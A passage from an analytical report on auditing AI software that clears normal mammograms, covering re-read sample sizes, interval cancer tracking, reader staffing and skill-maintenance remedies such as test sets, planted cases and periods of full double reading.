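The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. With p₀ = 0.0002 and p₁ = 0.0004, n is about 40,000. Re-readers would find about eight cancers in that many scans at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and the service would raise the alarm at about 13.

This assumes that re-readers find every cancer. They won't, because the cancers on cleared scans are mostly subtle. A single reader would have found only about six of Córdoba's 11, or 55%. The service would then need about 74,000 re-readings. For a service that clears 64,000 scans a year, the time needed to notice a doubling would be:

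| Share of cleared scans re-read | Readings a year | Re-readers find every cancer | Re-readers find 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,200 | 13 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 6,400 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 32,000 | 15 months | 28 months |
| 100% | 64,000 | 8 months | 14 months |

During that time the AI would be missing about 13 more cancers a year than before. A 10% sample is too small to catch this increase, but it could catch a serious failure. If misses rose tenfold, to 2 per 1,000, about 1,500 re-readings would be enough, and a 10% sample would reach that number in less than three months.

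Services can pool their results to get an answer sooner. If all of Vara's current screenings went through AI clearing and radiologists re-read 10% of the cleared scans, they would re-read 40,000 scans in about ten weeks. Pooling works for finding faults that every site shares, such as a bad software update, but it would hide a fault caused by one hospital's new machine.

A service could also re-read the scans that the AI only just cleared. In the Norwegian data, scans that scored 6 or 7 on the older version of Transpara made up 28% of the low-scoring group but contained 15 of its 32 cancers. Re-reading those scans would therefore find more cancers for the same effort than re-reading low-scoring scans at random. However, five of the 32 cancers had a score of 1, the lowest possible, so a service that re-read only borderline scans would have missed them.

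Cervical screening laboratories have long faced the same choice. CDC, the American public health agency, held that a laboratory can measure its missed cases accurately only by re-reading a random sample of its slides. AutoPap, the machine that could set aside a quarter of slides, also picked at least 15% for a second manual review, according to a copy of the FDA record on PubAnnotation. Because the machine picked those slides, the second review was not a random check of its work.

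Re-reading is also easy to drop when staff are short. *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* describes a laboratory that tried to check its negative slides, either by fully re-reading a random 10% or by quickly reviewing all of them, but severe staff shortages sometimes made this impossible. Many screening services want AI to clear scans because they lack readers, so they could have the same problem.

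### Waiting for missed cancers to surface

A service can find some of the AI's misses by tracking interval cancers, without re-reading thousands of normal scans. If 64,000 cleared scans had the same rate of interval cancers as the low-scoring scans in Norway, about 50 women would be diagnosed before their next screen two years later. Two people could review these women's earlier mammograms in about 100 readings.

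England already has a system for reviewing the earlier scans of women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Its official guidance, *Breast screening*, requires at least two reviewers to look at the earlier mammogram independently, before they see the images taken at diagnosis. About 80% of women with interval cancers had no cancer visible on the earlier scan, 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them, and 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* gives screening services six months from diagnosis to complete the review.

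The cancers themselves take much longer to appear. Scientist Live's *First UK data on breast cancers that occur between screenings* reports that 0.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative screen, 1.13 in the second year and 1.22 in the third. At those rates, after one year a British service would have learned of less than a fifth of its interval cancers. Where women are screened every two years, these cancers can take up to two years to appear.

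The number of interval cancers also rises only slightly when the AI misses more cancers, because most interval cancers were not visible at screening. In the study by Larsen and colleagues, 61 interval cancers followed scans that the older version of Transpara scored from 1 to 7, and 67 followed scans that the newer version scored in this range. If AI had cleared these scans, and all the cancers that radiologists found in them had instead surfaced before the next screen, the totals would have been 93 and 77, respectively. The older version would have missed three times as many of the cancers that radiologists found, but its interval cancer count would have been only a fifth higher.

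Many missed cancers are found only at the next screen, rather than between rounds as interval cancers. According to *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, Dutch screening found 0.11 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations at the next round, while 0.038 per 1,000 surfaced between rounds. About three-quarters of these missed cancers were therefore found at the next screen.

Even if every cancer the AI missed were diagnosed before the next screen, a service would need about 170,000 cleared scans to notice from its interval cancers (those diagnosed between screens) that misses had doubled. If only a quarter were, it would need more than two million. It could improve on this by also looking up the earlier AI score for every cancer found at the next screen, and by counting only cancers that reviewers can see on the earlier scan. This would take little work, but the results would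 still arrive years late.

Large changes show up in interval cancer rates. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* used Australian records from 2002 to 2016 and estimated that the switch to digital machines added 0.75 interval cancers per 1,000 screens, though the rate later fell. That is nearly four times the increase that the extra missed cancers considered here would cause, even if all of those cancers surfaced between screens.

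A service needs to check a random sample of the cleared scans and also track cancers that surface later. The sample can give early warning of a serious failure, and the later cancers show which kinds the AI tends to miss.

### What the returning reader has to do

Vara compares its clearing software to an autopilot that handles the long, stable stretches of a flight. ATMON signals to radiologists "when to take back control", as pilots do for take-off, landing and emergencies.

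Radiologists would have some advantages over pilots. If ATMON worked, they would not have to react within seconds or notice the AI's failure themselves. They would also have kept reading the most suspicious scans. But ATMON would return to them the plainly normal scans that they had stopped reading, whereas pilots take over parts of a flight that they regularly practise.

A reader used to seeing about one cancer in every 50 scans would suddenly see one in 140. If her habits persisted, as participants' habits did in the blood-cell experiments, she might recall too many healthy women at first. She might also have to work without the AI's marks, because a fault that makes the AI unsafe for clearing scans could also make its marks unreliable.

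She might also have a backlog. If the fault began three months before the alarm, the AI would have cleared about 16,000 scans in that time. Reading each twice would take about 32,000 readings, on top of the new scans arriving each day.

### How many readers to keep

A service that reads 100,000 scans twice needs 40 readers if each does 5,000 readings a year. After AI clears 64% of scans, two people still read each of the other 36,000, which makes 72,000 readings. Fifteen readers could do that. The service could instead keep all 40 and give each of them less to read:

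| Readings per reader each year | 15 readers | 40 readers |
|---|---|---|
| While AI clears scans | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| After a return to full double reading | 13,300 | 5,000 |

If the service kept only 15 readers and returned to full reading, each would have nearly three times her previous workload, which is more than the 10,000 scans a year above which sensitivity fell among Norwegian radiologists. If it kept all 40, it could return to full reading easily, but until then each would read too few scans to meet the English or Australian minimum.

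Vara's certificate requires only one radiologist to read each scan that the AI does not clear. A service that used single reading for these scans would need eight readers. If it went back to double reading, each of them would have 25,000 scans to read a year, more than five times as many as before.

Tripling the reading done by 15 readers may be more feasible than it sounds, because reading takes up only about 9% of a Norwegian screening radiologist's working time. At 59 seconds a scan, each reader's extra 8,500 readings would take about 140 hours a year. A service could probably find the extra hours for a few weeks by postponing other work. If the AI stayed off for a year, those hours would be taken from clinics and biopsies, just when fuller reading might be producing more recalls.

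Borrowing readers from a neighbouring service would help if the fault was local. But a faulty software update would affect every service using that software, so they would all need extra readers in the same week.

### What it costs to keep readers in practice

In the service of 100,000 women with 15 readers, AI clearing would save 128,000 readings a year. The main remedies would use up part of that:

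| Remedy | Extra readings a year |
|---|---|
| Re-reading a random 10% of cleared scans once | 6,400 |
| Reviewing the earlier scans of women with interval cancers | about 100 |
| Giving each reader one 60-case test set | 900 |
| Planting 100 old scans in the double-reading list | 200 |
| Four weeks of full double reading | 9,800 |

Test sets are cheap and give quick results. In Britain's PERFORMS scheme, readers judge a test set of difficult mammograms with known outcomes. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, English screening radiologists must already take part in outside quality checks, and their results are compared each year with their everyday performance. A service could use such a scheme to test its readers without AI before the AI starts clearing scans and every year afterwards.

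One reader's score would be weak evidence on its own. If 20 of the 60 cases had cancer, a fall in sensitivity from 83% to 73% would mean two more misses, which could easily be chance. Across 15 readers, the same fall would mean 30 more misses, which would be hard to dismiss if the two sets were equally difficult.

The same sets can test the AI. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that ran two versions of Lunit's software on 600 PERFORMS cases and compared them with more than 1,200 human readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, a difference that could be due to chance. A service could run such a test on an update before using it on patients. But test sets consist of old images, so they can't show how the AI will perform on a hospital's new machine. They also contain far more cancers than a screening list, which may change how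 people read them.

Planted cases avoid some of that problem, because readers don't know which scans are tests. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can slip old mammograms into its routine lists. Planting known cancers among the cleared scans that people re-read would also measure what share of cancers the audit catches. If re-readers found only half of them, the service could double its estimate of the AI's misses, provided the planted cancers were as subtle as the ones the AI clears. The service would have to make sure that no planted scan led to a letter or an appointment.

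The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff use a simulator to practise overriding wrong AI results. This would help with errors on the scans that radiologists still read, but would do little to prepare them to read thousands of normal scans without AI.

Periods of full reading come closest to the real task. Four weeks a year would let every reader see normal scans as often as they naturally occur. These weeks would also serve as an audit, because two people would read each of the roughly 4,900 scans that the AI would have cleared. Most importantly, the service would find out whether it could cope with full reading. With 15 readers, each would have about 256 scans to read in such a week instead of 92, which would take about four hours.

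No study has shown that these remedies preserve radiologists' skill while AI clears scans, and the colonoscopy studies offer only mixed support for having clinicians regularly work without AI. Test sets and planted cases can at least reveal a decline in skill, and they cost so little that a service has no good reason to skip them.

Keeping spare readers is the most expensive remedy, but the audit could give some of them enough work to stay in practice. To keep all 40 readers at 5,000 scans a year, the service would have to give them 128,000 extra readings, all the reading that clearing had saved. If it instead re-read 40,000 cleared scans a year, it could keep 23 readers in practice. If the service then returned to full reading, each would have about 8,700 scans a year, less than twice her usual number. Until then, the service would still do 44% less reading than before clearing, compared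 with 64% less if it kept only 15 readers and re-read nothing.
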